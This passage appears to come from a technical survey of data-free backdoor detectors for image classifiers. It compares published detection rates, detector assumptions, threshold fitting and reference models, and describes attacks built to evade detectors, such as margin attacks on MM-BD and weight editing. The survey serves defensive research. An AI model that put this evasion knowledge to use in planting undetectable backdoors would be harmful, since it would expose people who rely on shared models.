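BARBIE's average TPR is 99.60%, 11.48 percentage points above FreeEagle's. Most of the difference comes from MNIST and ImageNette. For NARCISSUS on CIFAR-10, a platform might well prefer FreeEagle, which flagged 1.38% of the clean networks, compared with 3.65% for BARBIE, or about 14 false alarms instead of 36 among 990 clean uploads. However, FreeEagle had the advantage of a threshold chosen for this attack.

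FreeEagle's success on NARCISSUS is surprising because Fu and colleagues attribute the bias it measures to relabelled images from other classes, which clean-label attacks don't use. HTell's premise, that a backdoor enlarges the target class's region of the latent space, may explain the result better. FreeEagle's dummy representations of other classes could then lie closer to that region and give the target class a higher probability, whatever labels the attacker used. Neither group has measured this distance in clean-label networks.

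Neither attack succeeded on the ResNet-50 networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, so there are no detection rates for tasks with many classes. BARBIE's detection rates were high on earlier attacks but not on a newer clean-label attack in *Checkerboard*, where its official code missed nearly all of the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks.

### FreeEagle and BARBIE on input-aware triggers

In an all-to-one attack, every trigger leads to the same target class. Zhang and colleagues tested FreeEagle, BARBIE and ABS on all-to-one input-aware attacks. The table gives the TPR.

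| Dataset and network | FreeEagle | BARBIE | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-7 | 17.95% | 99.89% | 48.91% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 32.79% | 100% | 6.54% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-50 | 58.38% | 100% | 65.19% |
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | 98.45% | 100% | 98.35% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 26.93% | 100% | 99.33% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.63% | 90.00% | 97.08% |

FreeEagle does not look for a common pixel pattern, so its low rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 need another explanation. One possible cause is the attacker's extra training pictures, which keep their correct labels but carry a pattern generated for a different picture. Suppose a picture of a cat carries a pattern made for a picture of a dog. Early in training, the network may give the cat picture a high probability of being the target class, "grey wolf". Training on the correct label then lowers the "grey wolf" weights on both cat features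 and trigger features, which removes some of the bias FreeEagle measures. Ordinary cover samples do not have this effect because they come from other classes.

That account doesn't explain the 98.45% on GTSRB. FreeEagle also found at least 96% of the source-agnostic patch, blended, filter and composite backdoors on that dataset, so backdoors in these GoogLeNet networks may be easy to detect. On TinyImageNet, it found 41.63% of the input-aware backdoors but none of the patch or blended ones, so triggers that vary from picture to picture are not always harder for FreeEagle to detect than fixed ones.

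BARBIE detected almost all the backdoored classifiers on the four smaller datasets. But as with composite triggers, its detections may be partly due to the unusual training pictures, which here carry generated patterns. A fair control would be a clean classifier trained on pictures with the same patterns, all correctly labelled.

On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, ABS did about as well as BARBIE or better, and it flagged at most 0.3% of the clean networks, while BARBIE flagged more than 5%. If a platform has a few clean pictures, a sample-specific trigger on a task with many classes may therefore not be a reason to use a data-free method. The published BARBIE tests do not include a warped trigger.

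### When every class is a target

In an all-to-all attack, every class is a target for pictures of some other class. *BadNets* introduced a simple version in which the trigger makes the network assign each picture to the class after its true one, with the last class wrapping around to the first. Any detector that looks for one outlying class should have difficulty with such an attack, because there are no untargeted classes to compare against.

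Suppose nine classes have margins of 34, 36, 38, 40, 40, 40, 42, 44 and 46, and the tenth has a margin of 47. In a clean network the margins might be around 20, so all ten are abnormally large. But MM-BD fits its null distribution to the other nine, obtains a p-value of about 0.2 for the tenth, and does not flag the network. In this case, as Wang, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge, a defender needs a margin threshold set in advance.

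Zhang and colleagues also trained all-to-all versions of the input-aware attack, with the following detection rates.

| Dataset and network | FreeEagle | BARBIE | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-7 | 33.77% | 100% | 27.27% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 87.94% | 100% | 4.20% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-50 | 36.75% | 100% | 7.33% |
| GTSRB, GoogLeNet | 88.48% | 100% | 99.18% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 19.24% | 97.50% | 0% |
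| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | 32.68% | 97.14% | 0% |

ABS shows the expected effect most clearly. On the two datasets with the most classes, its TPR was above 97% with one target but fell to zero with many targets. On GTSRB, however, ABS found nearly all the backdoors in both cases.

FreeEagle's rate on CIFAR-10, by contrast, rose from 33% to 88%, possibly because it also treats unusually low scores as suspicious. Its score M depends only on the differences between the column averages, so adding the same amount to all of them would leave M unchanged. But a real attack probably raises some averages more than others. If the ten averages become 11, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 24, 25 and 26, then M = (26 − 24)/(24 − 14) = 0.2, well below the preset clean value of 1. FreeEagle could then flag this network even though no class stands out. Zhang and colleagues do not report the scores that would show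 whether this happened.

BARBIE avoids the difficulty because it compares the whole network with clean reference networks, not the classes with one another. DFBScanner also uses clean references, and Yu and colleagues report that it detected all 120 of their all-to-all networks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, across ten attacks and six architectures. They did not run FreeEagle, MM-BD or BARBIE on those networks.

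### Re-tests on a shared benchmark

In the DFBScanner benchmark, Yu and colleagues ran all three detectors on the same 1,200 all-to-one backdoored networks and 210 clean ones. Each cell gives the TPR, then the FPR.

| Dataset | Backdoored / clean networks | FreeEagle | MM-BD | BARBIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 / 22 | 35% / 14% | 60% / 23% | 95% / 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 180 / 66 | 27% / 18% | 33% / 29% | 86% / 62% |
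| GTSRB | 720 / 78 | 46% / 10% | 41% / 18% | 87% / 62% |
| TinyImageNet | 280 / 44 | 24% / 7% | 34% / 16% | 92% / 68% |
| All | 1,200 / 210 | 38% / 12% | 39% / 21% | 88% / 59% |

These rates are far below those originally claimed. MM-BD did little better than chance on CIFAR-10, where its developers found 91% of the backdoors in their main tests. BARBIE's TPR is high, but its advantage over FreeEagle is small once false alarms are counted. Its TPR exceeds its FPR by 29 points overall, compared with 26 points for FreeEagle and 17 for MM-BD.

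Weak attacks cannot explain the poor results, because most of the backdoors had an attack success rate above 90%. Badly chosen thresholds probably did not cause MM-BD's poor results, since Yu's group tuned them. The group points out that MM-BD's developers had tried only a few architectures. Yu's group was testing competitors of its own detector, so another test by researchers with no detector to promote would be valuable.

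The published rates combine all the triggers, so they do not give a separate figure for warps or sample-specific patterns. However, the benchmark's published composition allows some bounds to be calculated. Of its 1,200 backdoored networks, 700 have triggers produced by a warp, a generator network or another transformation of the image. The other 500 have simpler triggers, mainly patches and blended patterns. MM-BD missed 736 networks and FreeEagle missed 745, so at least 36 of MM-BD's misses and 45 of FreeEagle's had simpler triggers. BARBIE missed only about 146 networks, so it must have flagged at least 79% of the 700, but this is weaker evidence of detection because it also flagged 59% of the clean networks.

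Yu and colleagues also tested MM-BD on an attack that plants a backdoor by editing a finished network's weights, which takes about ten milliseconds. On both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, MM-BD found one of the backdoored VGG-16 networks and none of the ResNet-18s. On CIFAR-10, it flagged more clean networks than backdoored ones. It did better on attacks that flip individual bits of the stored weights, finding 17 of 40 backdoored networks and flagging 2 of 20 clean ones.

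The overfitting argument could explain the near-total failure on edited weights. An attacker who edits the weights directly does not train the network on the trigger, so the backdoor can work without the excess margin that repeated exposure to the trigger creates.

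## What each detector assumes about latent separability

MM-BD relies on a backdoor causing an excess margin, while FreeEagle and BARBIE rely on other side effects in the latent representations. Researchers often call such effects latent separability, but the term covers several claims, and a backdoor can violate one while another still holds.

### Three claims with one name

The most common claim is that training pictures labelled with the target class form two clusters in the latent space, one triggered and one clean, while pictures with any other label form a single cluster. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) describe this assumption in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* and find that a backdoor can keep a high attack success rate without this separation.

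BARBIE, by Zhang and colleagues, assumes that a latent representation with trigger features will dominate the output when mixed with another class's representation. The relative competition score measures this dominance.

Fu and colleagues base FreeEagle on the claim that the classifier part of a backdoored model gives trigger features priority over the source class's own features. This should leave a bias towards the target class even without the trigger.

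The claims are often true at the same time. One explanation Qi and colleagues give for the clusters is that the network learns a very strong trigger signal to override ordinary features. Only triggered pictures carry that signal, so they cluster apart from the rest.

Dominance does not require clusters, as a small invented example shows. A network's latent representation of each input consists of two numbers, the strength of the wolf features and the strength of the cat features. In the clean version, these numbers are also the logits. In the backdoored version, the feature extractor turns the trigger into ordinary wolf features, and the classifier part multiplies the wolf number by 3 to get the "grey wolf" logit.

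| Pictures | Latent representations in the backdoored network |
|---|---|
| Clean wolves | (3, 0), (4, 0), (5, 0) |
| Cats with the trigger | (3.5, 0), (4, 0), (4.5, 0) |
| Clean cats | (0, 3), (0, 4), (0, 5) |

The triggered cats lie among the clean wolves, so a cluster analysis cannot separate them. Mixing the triggered cat (4, 0) with a share β of the clean cat (0, 4) gives a "grey wolf" logit of 12·(1 − β) and a "cat" logit of 4·β, so the prediction changes at β = 0.75. In the clean network, the same mix starting from a wolf at (4, 0) gives logits of 4·(1 − β) and 4·β, so the prediction changes at β = 0.5.

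BARBIE could detect this difference even if triggered and clean pictures did not differ inside the suspicious network, because it compares the network's scores with those of clean networks. Zhang and colleagues use "latent separability" both for differences between networks and for differences between pictures within one network, so their claim seems to depend on clusters more than it does.

FreeEagle would find no sign of the backdoor here, even apart from its trouble with two-class tasks. The clean cat (0, 4) gets a "grey wolf" logit of 0 and a probability of 1.8% in both networks. FreeEagle depends on training also giving cat features some weight in the "grey wolf" logit. A weight of 0.2, for example, would raise that logit to 0.8 and the probability to 3.9%.

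BARBIE also detects more than dominance. It flags low scores as well as high ones, and in the test on real pictures, some attacks made the target class easier to displace rather than harder. BARBIE therefore assumes only that a backdoor pushes some indicator outside the clean range, in either direction.

MM-BD does not depend on any of the three claims as stated. Wang, Xiang and colleagues assume that the network overfits to the trigger and that the overfitting shows in the logits, wherever in the network it arises. But an attack that removes the latent difference can also remove the excess margin that MM-BD measures. If the trigger produces only ordinary wolf features at ordinary strength, and the classifier part processes them as usual, even the image that maximizes the "grey wolf" margin will not have an unusually large one. This may be why MM-BD detected none of the backdoors when Yang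 and colleagues tested it against an attack that makes triggered and clean representations indistinguishable.

### Separability changes from layer to layer

FreeEagle and BARBIE each cut the network at one layer, so it matters which layers separate triggered inputs from clean ones. *FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) looked for clusters at shallow, middle and deep layers of ResNet-18 networks trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. For an all-to-all patch attack, triggered and clean images were separated at layers such as the 6th and 10th, but less so in deeper layers. For an all-to-all warping attack, they overlapped at most layers.

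These are two-dimensional plots of 2,000 pictures per attack, so an overlap does not prove that the difference has disappeared. Neither detector directly needs the clusters they show. But the plots suggest a risk in cutting the network too late. If a triggered stop sign has the same representation as an ordinary speed-limit sign at the cut, the classifier part receives no trigger features that it could rank or that could dominate.

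If the network is cut too early, on the other hand, the trigger's features may not have formed yet. Fu and colleagues cut ResNet-50 at the 10th layer, while Zhang and colleagues cut it at the 22nd. The plots suggest that the best layer varies with the attack, so neither choice will probably suit every trigger.

FLARE avoids choosing a single layer by collecting unusual activations from every hidden layer. It can do this because the defender holds the training set, from which FLARE removes poisoned images. A defender without data could instead run FreeEagle or BARBIE at several cuts. In Yu and colleagues' tests, BARBIE took about an hour per GTSRB network, so three cuts would take about three hours. Using three cuts would also raise the false alarm rate, to about 14% if each cut wrongly flagged 5% of clean networks and the errors were independent.

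Training conditions also affect the clusters. When Tang and colleagues added cover samples to a source-specific attack, the clusters in their plot merged. Qi and colleagues found that triggered and clean pictures stayed visibly separate under this attack when they trained the network with standard data augmentation. FreeEagle is also worse at distinguishing networks with source-specific backdoors from clean ones when they are trained without augmentation. The two observations may have the same cause, such as a weaker trigger signal, but nobody has tested both on the same networks.

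Hou and colleagues also measured how quickly networks learn a backdoor. With a single target class, attack success rose to nearly 100% within the first ten passes through the training data. In all-to-all attacks, it stayed below the accuracy on clean pictures, and predictions on triggered pictures were about as sensitive to disturbances as predictions on clean ones. They conclude that networks have difficulty overfitting to the poisoned pictures in these attacks, and MM-BD relies on that overfitting.

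Yet MM-BD reports abnormally large margins in its own all-to-all networks. The triggers may explain the difference. In MM-BD's test, each target class had its own patch, so the patch alone predicted the label. In the attacks Hou's group studied, the same kind of trigger leads to different classes depending on the picture, so the network also has to use the picture's content. MM-BD's all-to-all result may therefore not carry over to attacks with one shared trigger, even if the defender has a fixed margin threshold.

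### Backdoors with reduced separability

Zhang and colleagues tested FreeEagle and BARBIE on two attacks by Qi's group, Adaptive-Patch and Adaptive-Blend, which remove the separate clusters. The table compares FreeEagle's TPR on these attacks with its TPR on ordinary source-agnostic patches and blended triggers.

| Dataset | Ordinary patch | Adaptive-Patch | Ordinary blended | Adaptive-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
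| MNIST | 98.63% | 86.42% | 97.14% | 23.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 59.51% | 73.91% | 38.76% |
| ImageNette | 90.48% | 63.07% | 82.86% | 69.68% |
| GTSRB | 98.53% | 97.11% | 96.00% | 94.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.47% | 89.05% | 55.69% | 3.10% |
| TinyImageNet | 0% | 47.91% | 0% | 5.62% |

BARBIE detected every backdoored network in these tests except 0.4% of those with Adaptive-Patch on ImageNette. On the four smaller datasets, it outperformed FreeEagle on the two attacks by an average of 33.37 percentage points.

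FreeEagle does not look for clusters, so their absence alone should not affect it. But Qi's group also tried to keep the network from learning an unusually strong trigger signal. A weaker signal could leave a smaller bias in the classifier part, which would explain the drop in detection rate on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It does not explain the results on GTSRB, where the rate barely changed, or on TinyImageNet, where FreeEagle found nearly half of the Adaptive-Patch backdoors after missing every ordinary patch.

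Using clean images did not make detection reliable either. ABS, which uses them, detected at least 94% of the Adaptive-Patch backdoors on every dataset, but its detection rate on Adaptive-Blend ranged from 0.60% on TinyImageNet to 94.77% on GTSRB.

All of these backdoors are source-agnostic. When Zhang's group tried to make source-specific versions, the attack success rate was 1.91% on CIFAR-10 and 3.52% on GTSRB, so there was no working backdoor to detect. It may be hard to reduce separability while restricting the backdoor to one source class, at least with these two attacks.

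Fu and colleagues ran two tests against FreeEagle, with patch, blended and filter triggers together. The first removed the network's near-certainty about the target class. FreeEagle's TPR fell only slightly, from 99% to 93% on GTSRB and from 88% to 82% on CIFAR-10. This test is fairly weak because FreeEagle measures the probability that the target class receives on other classes' dummies, not the network's confidence on pictures labelled with the target class.

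The second test removed the backdoor from the classifier part, leaving it only in the feature extractor. FreeEagle's TPR then fell to 44% on GTSRB and 43% on CIFAR-10. But on GTSRB the attack success rate also fell, to about 5%, so the backdoors FreeEagle missed were nearly useless. Fu and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot evade an early cut and keep a usable backdoor.

On CIFAR-10, FreeEagle was less reliable when the backdoor extended past its cut at the 8th layer. It found 67% of the backdoors that reached the 11th layer and 76% of those that reached the 14th. These backdoors matter more than the nearly useless ones that occupy fewer layers, because attack success rises with the number of layers occupied.

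### Backdoored self-supervised encoders

A self-supervised encoder is a feature extractor that learns without class labels to give similar images similar representations. A user can download one and train a small classifier on top of it for a new task. If the encoder has a backdoor, the classifier can inherit it even if the user's training images are clean.

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 and added classifiers for GTSRB or SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. They used two attacks, BadEncoder and DRUPE. DRUPE also makes the overall distributions of triggered and clean representations more similar. Each cell gives the TPR, then the FPR.

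| Attack | Classifier's task | FreeEagle | BARBIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | SVHN | 0.08% / 1.21% | 97.78% / 5.93% |
| BadEncoder | GTSRB | 8.08% / 7.14% | 98.99% / 5.82% |
| DRUPE | SVHN | 9.38% / 5.14% | 74.44% / 5.93% |
| DRUPE | GTSRB | 46.89% / 4.82% | 85.98% / 5.82% |

FreeEagle did no better than chance on BadEncoder, which is hard to reconcile with Fu's conclusion about early cuts. Zhang's group cut the networks in the middle of the encoder, so the classifier part included the encoder's second half, which should contain part of the backdoor.

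Zhang and colleagues suggest that self-supervised representations already group by label, which helps to hide a backdoor. The small classifier on top may also matter, because it trains only on correctly labelled pictures and so doesn't learn to give the target class extra weight on other classes' features. The bias that FreeEagle measures would then have to come entirely from the encoder.

BARBIE detected most of these backdoors only after Zhang and colleagues modified it to subtract each indicator's average value in clean networks before checking its range. This can make the test stricter, because BARBIE widens a range by scaling its limits. With a factor of 1.25, a range from 0.40 to 0.60 becomes 0.32 to 0.75. After subtracting an average of 0.50, the same range runs from −0.10 to 0.10 and widens to only ±0.125, which is 0.375 to 0.625 on the original scale. A score of 0.70 would therefore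 fail the modified check even though it passes the original one.

They also lowered α, the weight that makes isolated representations suppress other classes, from 0.5 to 0.001. With α this low, the isolated and ordinary searches are almost the same. A defender therefore needs different settings for an encoder than for an ordinary classifier, and Zhang and colleagues describe no comparable adjustment for FreeEagle. DRUPE still lowered BARBIE's TPR by 23 points on SVHN and 13 on GTSRB, so reduced separability affects BARBIE, at least in encoders.

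### Attacks aimed at BARBIE and MM-BD

Zhang and colleagues designed two attacks against BARBIE. One removes the distance between triggered representations and those of clean target-class pictures. The other spreads out the triggered representations so that they no longer lie close together. BARBIE's TPR was 99.69% in one setting on MNIST and 100% in every other setting, with the same FPR as before.

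These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Cluster-based detectors measure distance and compactness, whereas BARBIE measures which representation dominates in a mixture. Neither attack tries to keep the relative competition scores within the range of clean networks. The results show that BARBIE does not depend on clusters, but not how well it would work against an attacker who targets those scores.

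The attacks may even have helped BARBIE. It missed about 5% of the ordinary source-specific patch backdoors on MNIST and 7% on CIFAR-10, but none on either dataset when the attack removed the distance between representations. The unusual training may have moved these networks further from the clean reference networks. Testing BARBIE on clean networks trained with the same constraint on their representations would show how much of the detection is due to the training itself. The results also don't include attack success rates for the backdoored networks trained this way.

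BARBIE had a very different result on an attack that someone else designed, missing nearly all the CIFAR-10 networks with the clean-label backdoor from *Checkerboard*.

MM-BD's own developers, Wang, Xiang and colleagues, tested it with an attack on the margin itself. The attack evaded detection, and the backdoor still worked on 96% of triggered pictures. This test was harder than the ones BARBIE faced, so BARBIE's near-perfect record is not comparable with MM-BD's failure and gives no reason to think that BARBIE would survive an equally direct attack.

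### The assumptions side by side

The table includes the detectors that use only the final layer or start from noise. "Several targets" means that the classifier can assign different triggered pictures to different classes, as in an all-to-all attack.

| Detector | Where it looks | One target class or several | Direction of the anomaly | Dependence on the number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
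| DF-TND | neurons before the final classification layers, then the logits | several possible in principle, since it checks each class against a threshold | high | no minimum beyond two |
| Trojan signatures | average weights in the final layer | one | high | cannot work with two classes |
| DFBScanner | weights and biases in the final layer | one or several | any departure from the clean pattern | reference networks need the same list of classes |
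| FreeEagle | outputs of the classifier part, cut near the middle or earlier | one; mixed results with several | high or low | cannot work with two classes; missed all patch and blended backdoors with 200 |
| MM-BD | logits of the whole network | one; several only with a preset margin threshold | high | no usable p-value with two classes |
| BARBIE | mixtures at one layer, usually near the middle | one or several | high or low | compares pairs, so two could suffice in principle; the number of scores grows roughly with the square of the number of classes |

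## Thresholds and reference models: what data-free detection still needs

A defender needs a threshold for how unusual a detector's score must be before calling a classifier backdoored. MM-BD takes its threshold from a statistical convention, while most of the other detectors take theirs from models already known to be clean or backdoored.

| Detector | What raises an alarm | Clean reference models | Backdoored reference models |
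|---|---|---|---|
| DF-TND | a large rise in one logit | needed, because logits have no fixed scale | none in principle |
| Trojan signatures | a high Q value | none with the published table; 502 in the benchmark that gave a better threshold | none with the table; 174 in the benchmark |
| DFBScanner | low similarity to the average clean network | 160 | 864 |
| FreeEagle | a score far from the usual clean score | up to 60 per setting | up to 60 per setting |
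| MM-BD | a p-value below 0.05 | none | none |
| BARBIE | an indicator outside its widened clean range | about 60 per task | none |

Wang, Xiang and colleagues kept MM-BD's threshold at 0.05 in every experiment, although they chose the best threshold for each competing detector. A defender with no models other than the one being inspected could have obtained the main results for MM-BD, but not those for FreeEagle or BARBIE.

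### How FreeEagle's threshold was fitted

For each combination of dataset, network and attack, Fu and colleagues randomly drew 30% of the clean models and 30% of the backdoored ones. They chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the clean models in this sample, then applied it to the remaining 70% of models. They repeated this for ten random draws and averaged the results.

Read literally, the rule uses only clean models, because a false positive rate doesn't depend on backdoored ones. Two attacks on the same dataset and network should then get nearly the same threshold. A platform that knows an uploaded model's task but not its trigger may therefore be at less of a disadvantage than the separate thresholds suggest, if it has clean models for that task.

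Backdoored models can still help a researcher choose a threshold under the slightly different rule used by Zhang and colleagues, who looked for the highest TPR that kept the FPR below 5%. If the backdoored networks score far above the clean ones, many thresholds reach the same TPR, and the researcher can avoid false alarms by picking one between the two groups. This may be why FreeEagle flagged 0.4% of the clean CIFAR-10 networks in their fine-tuning test but 8.2% in their test of source-specific patches. A defender who has only clean models cannot see where the gap is between the two groups.

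Zhang's group first tried the fixed thresholds published for FreeEagle and the other baselines, which gave extremely poor results on the group's networks. Defenders apparently need to set thresholds using their own models instead of relying on published ones.

Even 60 clean models give only a rough estimate of the false positive rate (FPR). If 3 of the 60 score above the threshold, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%. In the main tests by Zhang and colleagues, FreeEagle's FPR on the remaining models ranged from 0% to 11.4%, although they had aimed for less than 5%.

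### One threshold for every task

Fu and colleagues also fitted a single threshold to all their models. The table compares the resulting TPR with the plain average TPR over the 26 separate settings. The FPR with the single threshold was 4% for FreeEagle and 5% for the others.

| Detector | Average TPR, separate thresholds | TPR, single threshold |
|---|---|---|
| FreeEagle | 83% | 65% |
| ANP | 60% | 33% |
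| ABS | 39% | 21% |
| Neural Cleanse | 36% | 28% |
| STRIP | 24% | 14% |
| DF-TND | 17% | 11% |

The comparison is approximate because some settings have more models than others. Even so, every detector performs much worse, and FreeEagle still performs far better than the rest.

If the fitting rule does not use backdoored models, the loss must come mainly from mixing tasks and architectures. Suppose the FreeEagle scores of clean networks are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 for task A, and between 0 and 2 for task B. With equal numbers of each, a threshold of 1.8 flags 5% of all the clean networks. A backdoored network for task A with a score of 1.2 goes undetected, although its score is more than twice that of any clean network for task A.

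A platform that has clean models for a task can set a separate threshold for that task. For a task without clean models, it could expect a result closer to the 65%, though even that may be optimistic because every task in the test had contributed to the shared threshold.

### BARBIE's 60 clean networks

Zhang and colleagues take BARBIE's ranges from 30% of their 200 clean networks per dataset. These networks share the suspect's architecture and training dataset. So BARBIE needs no images during an inspection, but training the clean networks beforehand required the full labelled training set.

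Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Ordinary CIFAR-10 training took 35 minutes in the MM-BD experiments, so 60 networks would take 35 hours at that rate. For the rare-disease classifier, the difficulty is getting images. A hospital that is not allowed to share patients' images might be willing to share networks trained on them, and BARBIE could then run where Neural Cleanse could not. The hospital would have to train dozens of these networks with the same architecture as the suspect classifier.

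BARBIE also becomes less strict as it uses more clean networks as references. When the share of clean networks used this way rose from 10% to 90%, the FPR fell sharply and the TPR fell slowly. With more references, it is more likely that one of them has an extreme value, which widens the range BARBIE accepts as clean.

### Choosing BARBIE's other settings

A defender also has to choose ω_max, which controls how far BARBIE widens the ranges, and γ, which controls how far it evens out differences between classes. Zhang's group set both separately for each dataset. For ResNet-50, ω_max was 0.35 on ImageNette, 0.65 on CIFAR-100 and 1.25 on TinyImageNet.

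Varying ω_max between 0.6 and 1.4 times the chosen value on the four smaller datasets changed the TPR and FPR gradually, so a slightly wrong value does little harm. But 1.4 times the ImageNette value is only 0.49, so the test does not show what would happen if a defender used the ImageNette value on TinyImageNet.

A defender can choose ω_max for a given false positive rate using only clean networks. The defender can compute the ranges from 48 of the 60 networks, count how many of the other 12 fall outside them, and repeat this with different groups of 12. Raising ω_max widens the ranges, so the defender can raise it until few clean networks fall outside. This procedure doesn't measure how many backdoored networks the wider ranges miss.

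Choosing γ is harder. A defender can use clean networks to check whether some classes have abnormal scores, which is the reason for setting γ above zero. But according to Zhang and colleagues, too large a γ also suppresses the abnormal scores of backdoored networks, and the defender needs backdoored networks to measure that effect. A defender with training data could make some by planting backdoors, but would then be tuning BARBIE to the attacks they had thought of.

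The BARBIE paper does not explain how its developers chose the values for the main tests. If they chose them by comparing detection rates, the published results depend on backdoored models, even though the ranges do not.

### Reference models that are themselves backdoored

A platform that takes its clean reference models from its own stock may include some backdoored ones. A single backdoored model can seriously weaken a method that sets its accepted range by the lowest and highest reference scores. If that model scores 0.80 on an indicator where no clean model exceeds 0.60, the range extends to 0.80, and a suspect model with the same backdoor passes on that indicator.

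Zhang and colleagues tested this with reference sets in which 5% or 10% of the models were backdoored. To limit the damage, they first removed outliers with the modified z-score, which measures distance from the median in the same way as Neural Cleanse's anomaly index. The table shows BARBIE's TPR on CIFAR-10. The last column is from a separate test that used clean reference models from another task.

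| Attack | All references clean | 5% backdoored | 10% backdoored | Clean, from another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, source-agnostic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Blended, source-agnostic | 98% | 97% | 100% | 50% |
| Filter, source-agnostic | 97% | 97% | 98% | 78% |
| Patch, source-specific | 93% | 92% | 92% | 60% |
| Blended, source-specific | 84% | 82% | 82% | 56% |
| Filter, source-specific | 93% | 83% | 88% | 43% |
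| NARCISSUS (clean-label) | 97% | 96% | 97% | 65% |

Contamination changed most of these rates by two points or less. The largest drop was for source-specific filters, where 5% contamination lowered the rate more than 10% did, so part of the drop is probably chance. The drops on the other datasets were also mostly small, although the TPR for source-agnostic filters on MNIST fell from 98% to 90% with 10% contamination.

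On ImageNette, the false positive rate rose from 3.6% to between 4.5% and 7.4%, perhaps because the outlier filter also removed clean networks with extreme values and so narrowed the ranges.

FreeEagle was less stable under the same conditions. With 5% contamination, its TPR fell from 74% to 39% on source-agnostic blended triggers on CIFAR-10, and from 90% to 49% on source-agnostic patch triggers on ImageNette. In some other tests, both its TPR and its FPR rose.

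The test covers a platform that has picked up a few bad models by accident. But an attacker could upload many backdoored models for an uncommon task, until they made up a third or half of those available. The median would then move towards the backdoored scores, and an outlier filter built around it would give less protection.

### Reference models from another task

The last column of the table gives BARBIE's results on CIFAR-10 networks when its reference models were clean networks trained on FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. The average TPR over all twelve attacks was 78.74%, at an FPR of 5.74%. This average is raised by the five composite, input-aware and fine-tuning attacks that are not in the table, because BARBIE found nearly all of those backdoors. The average TPR over the seven attacks in the table was 64%.

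The other substitutions worked better. For MNIST networks, the average TPR was 94.65% with FashionMNIST references and 90.58% with references trained on SVHN house numbers. For ImageNette networks, the average TPR was 86.57% with references trained on STL10, which also consists of colour photographs. The FPR was at most 6.53%. All these tasks have ten classes and each substitute has the suspect's architecture, so the results provide little evidence about tasks with an unusual number of classes.

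To get them, Zhang and colleagues had to loosen BARBIE's detection criteria. They raised ω_max to 4.5 for MNIST, 0.85 for CIFAR-10 and 1.3 for ImageNette, and allowed a few indicators to fall outside their ranges before BARBIE raised an alarm. They say only that they chose these values "based on empirical experiments".

This gap is serious because the right amount of loosening depends on how far clean networks for the suspect's task are from the substitutes. A defender without clean CIFAR-10 networks cannot measure that distance. The defender could get a rough guide by measuring it between two tasks with available clean networks, but the settings for MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ by a factor of five even though both used FashionMNIST as a substitute.

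FreeEagle's threshold hardly transferred between datasets. With STL10 references, it flagged between 85% and 100% of the clean ImageNette networks, and often a smaller share of the backdoored ones. Both datasets contain colour photographs in ten classes, all the networks were ResNet-50s, and FreeEagle's preset clean score is the same for both datasets. Clean scores must therefore depend on much more than the number of colour channels. ABS, by contrast, flagged no clean networks and few or no backdoored ones in most of the tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

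### MM-BD's false alarms

MM-BD avoids these difficulties because it uses the other classes of the suspicious network as its reference, but its FPR may not match the nominal 5%. Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested it on clean networks from four datasets. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for the true FPR.

| Dataset | False alarms | FPR | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 30 | 13.3% | 4% to 31% |
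| CIFAR-100 | 0 of 30 | 0% | 0% to 12% |
| TinyImageNet | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| GTSRB | 3 of 30 | 10% | 2% to 27% |

Thirty networks are too few to estimate a false-positive rate precisely. On CIFAR-10, MM-BD passed 26 of 30 clean networks, which is compatible with a true pass rate of roughly 70% to 95%. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 5% would raise four or more false alarms on 30 networks about 6% of the time. The CIFAR-10 result therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that MM-BD's true rate is above the nominal 5%. Nor does the absence of false alarms on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet prove that they are rare there.

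Across all four datasets, there were 7 false alarms in 100 clean networks. In the DFBScanner benchmark, Yu and colleagues recorded a false-alarm rate of 21% on 210 clean networks, and the difference is too large to be chance. However, they had tuned the threshold and may have accepted more false alarms to detect more backdoors.

At a p-value limit of 0.01, MM-BD had an FPR of 6.7% and a TPR of 85.3% on CIFAR-10. But a defender who picks a stricter limit because it lowers the FPR is relying on the clean networks used to measure that FPR, so MM-BD would then need reference models. The same table in the paper gives an FPR of 11.3% at the usual limit of 0.05, not 13.3%. No whole number of false alarms out of 30 gives 11.3%, so the two figures may come from different sets of networks.

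Wang, Xiang and colleagues suggest that unequal class sizes cause some of the false alarms on GTSRB, where some signs have ten times as many training pictures as others. A network can become overconfident about a class with many training pictures. To test this, they trained clean CIFAR-10 networks with 1,000 pictures of every class except "truck", which had more. MM-BD worked under moderate imbalance but raised false alarms when the imbalance was severe. A platform that has only the weights cannot check the class sizes for such an imbalance.

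MM-BD still detected the backdoor when the poisoned training set had exactly 4,000 pictures in each class, with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. In this test, it therefore wasn't just detecting the class imbalance that poisoning normally creates by enlarging the target class.

A large margin does not prove that a classifier has a backdoor. When a clean network was trained with an extra term that rewards a large margin for one class, it classified 91.42% of test pictures correctly and got a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹. The paper points out that an honest developer would have no reason to train that way.

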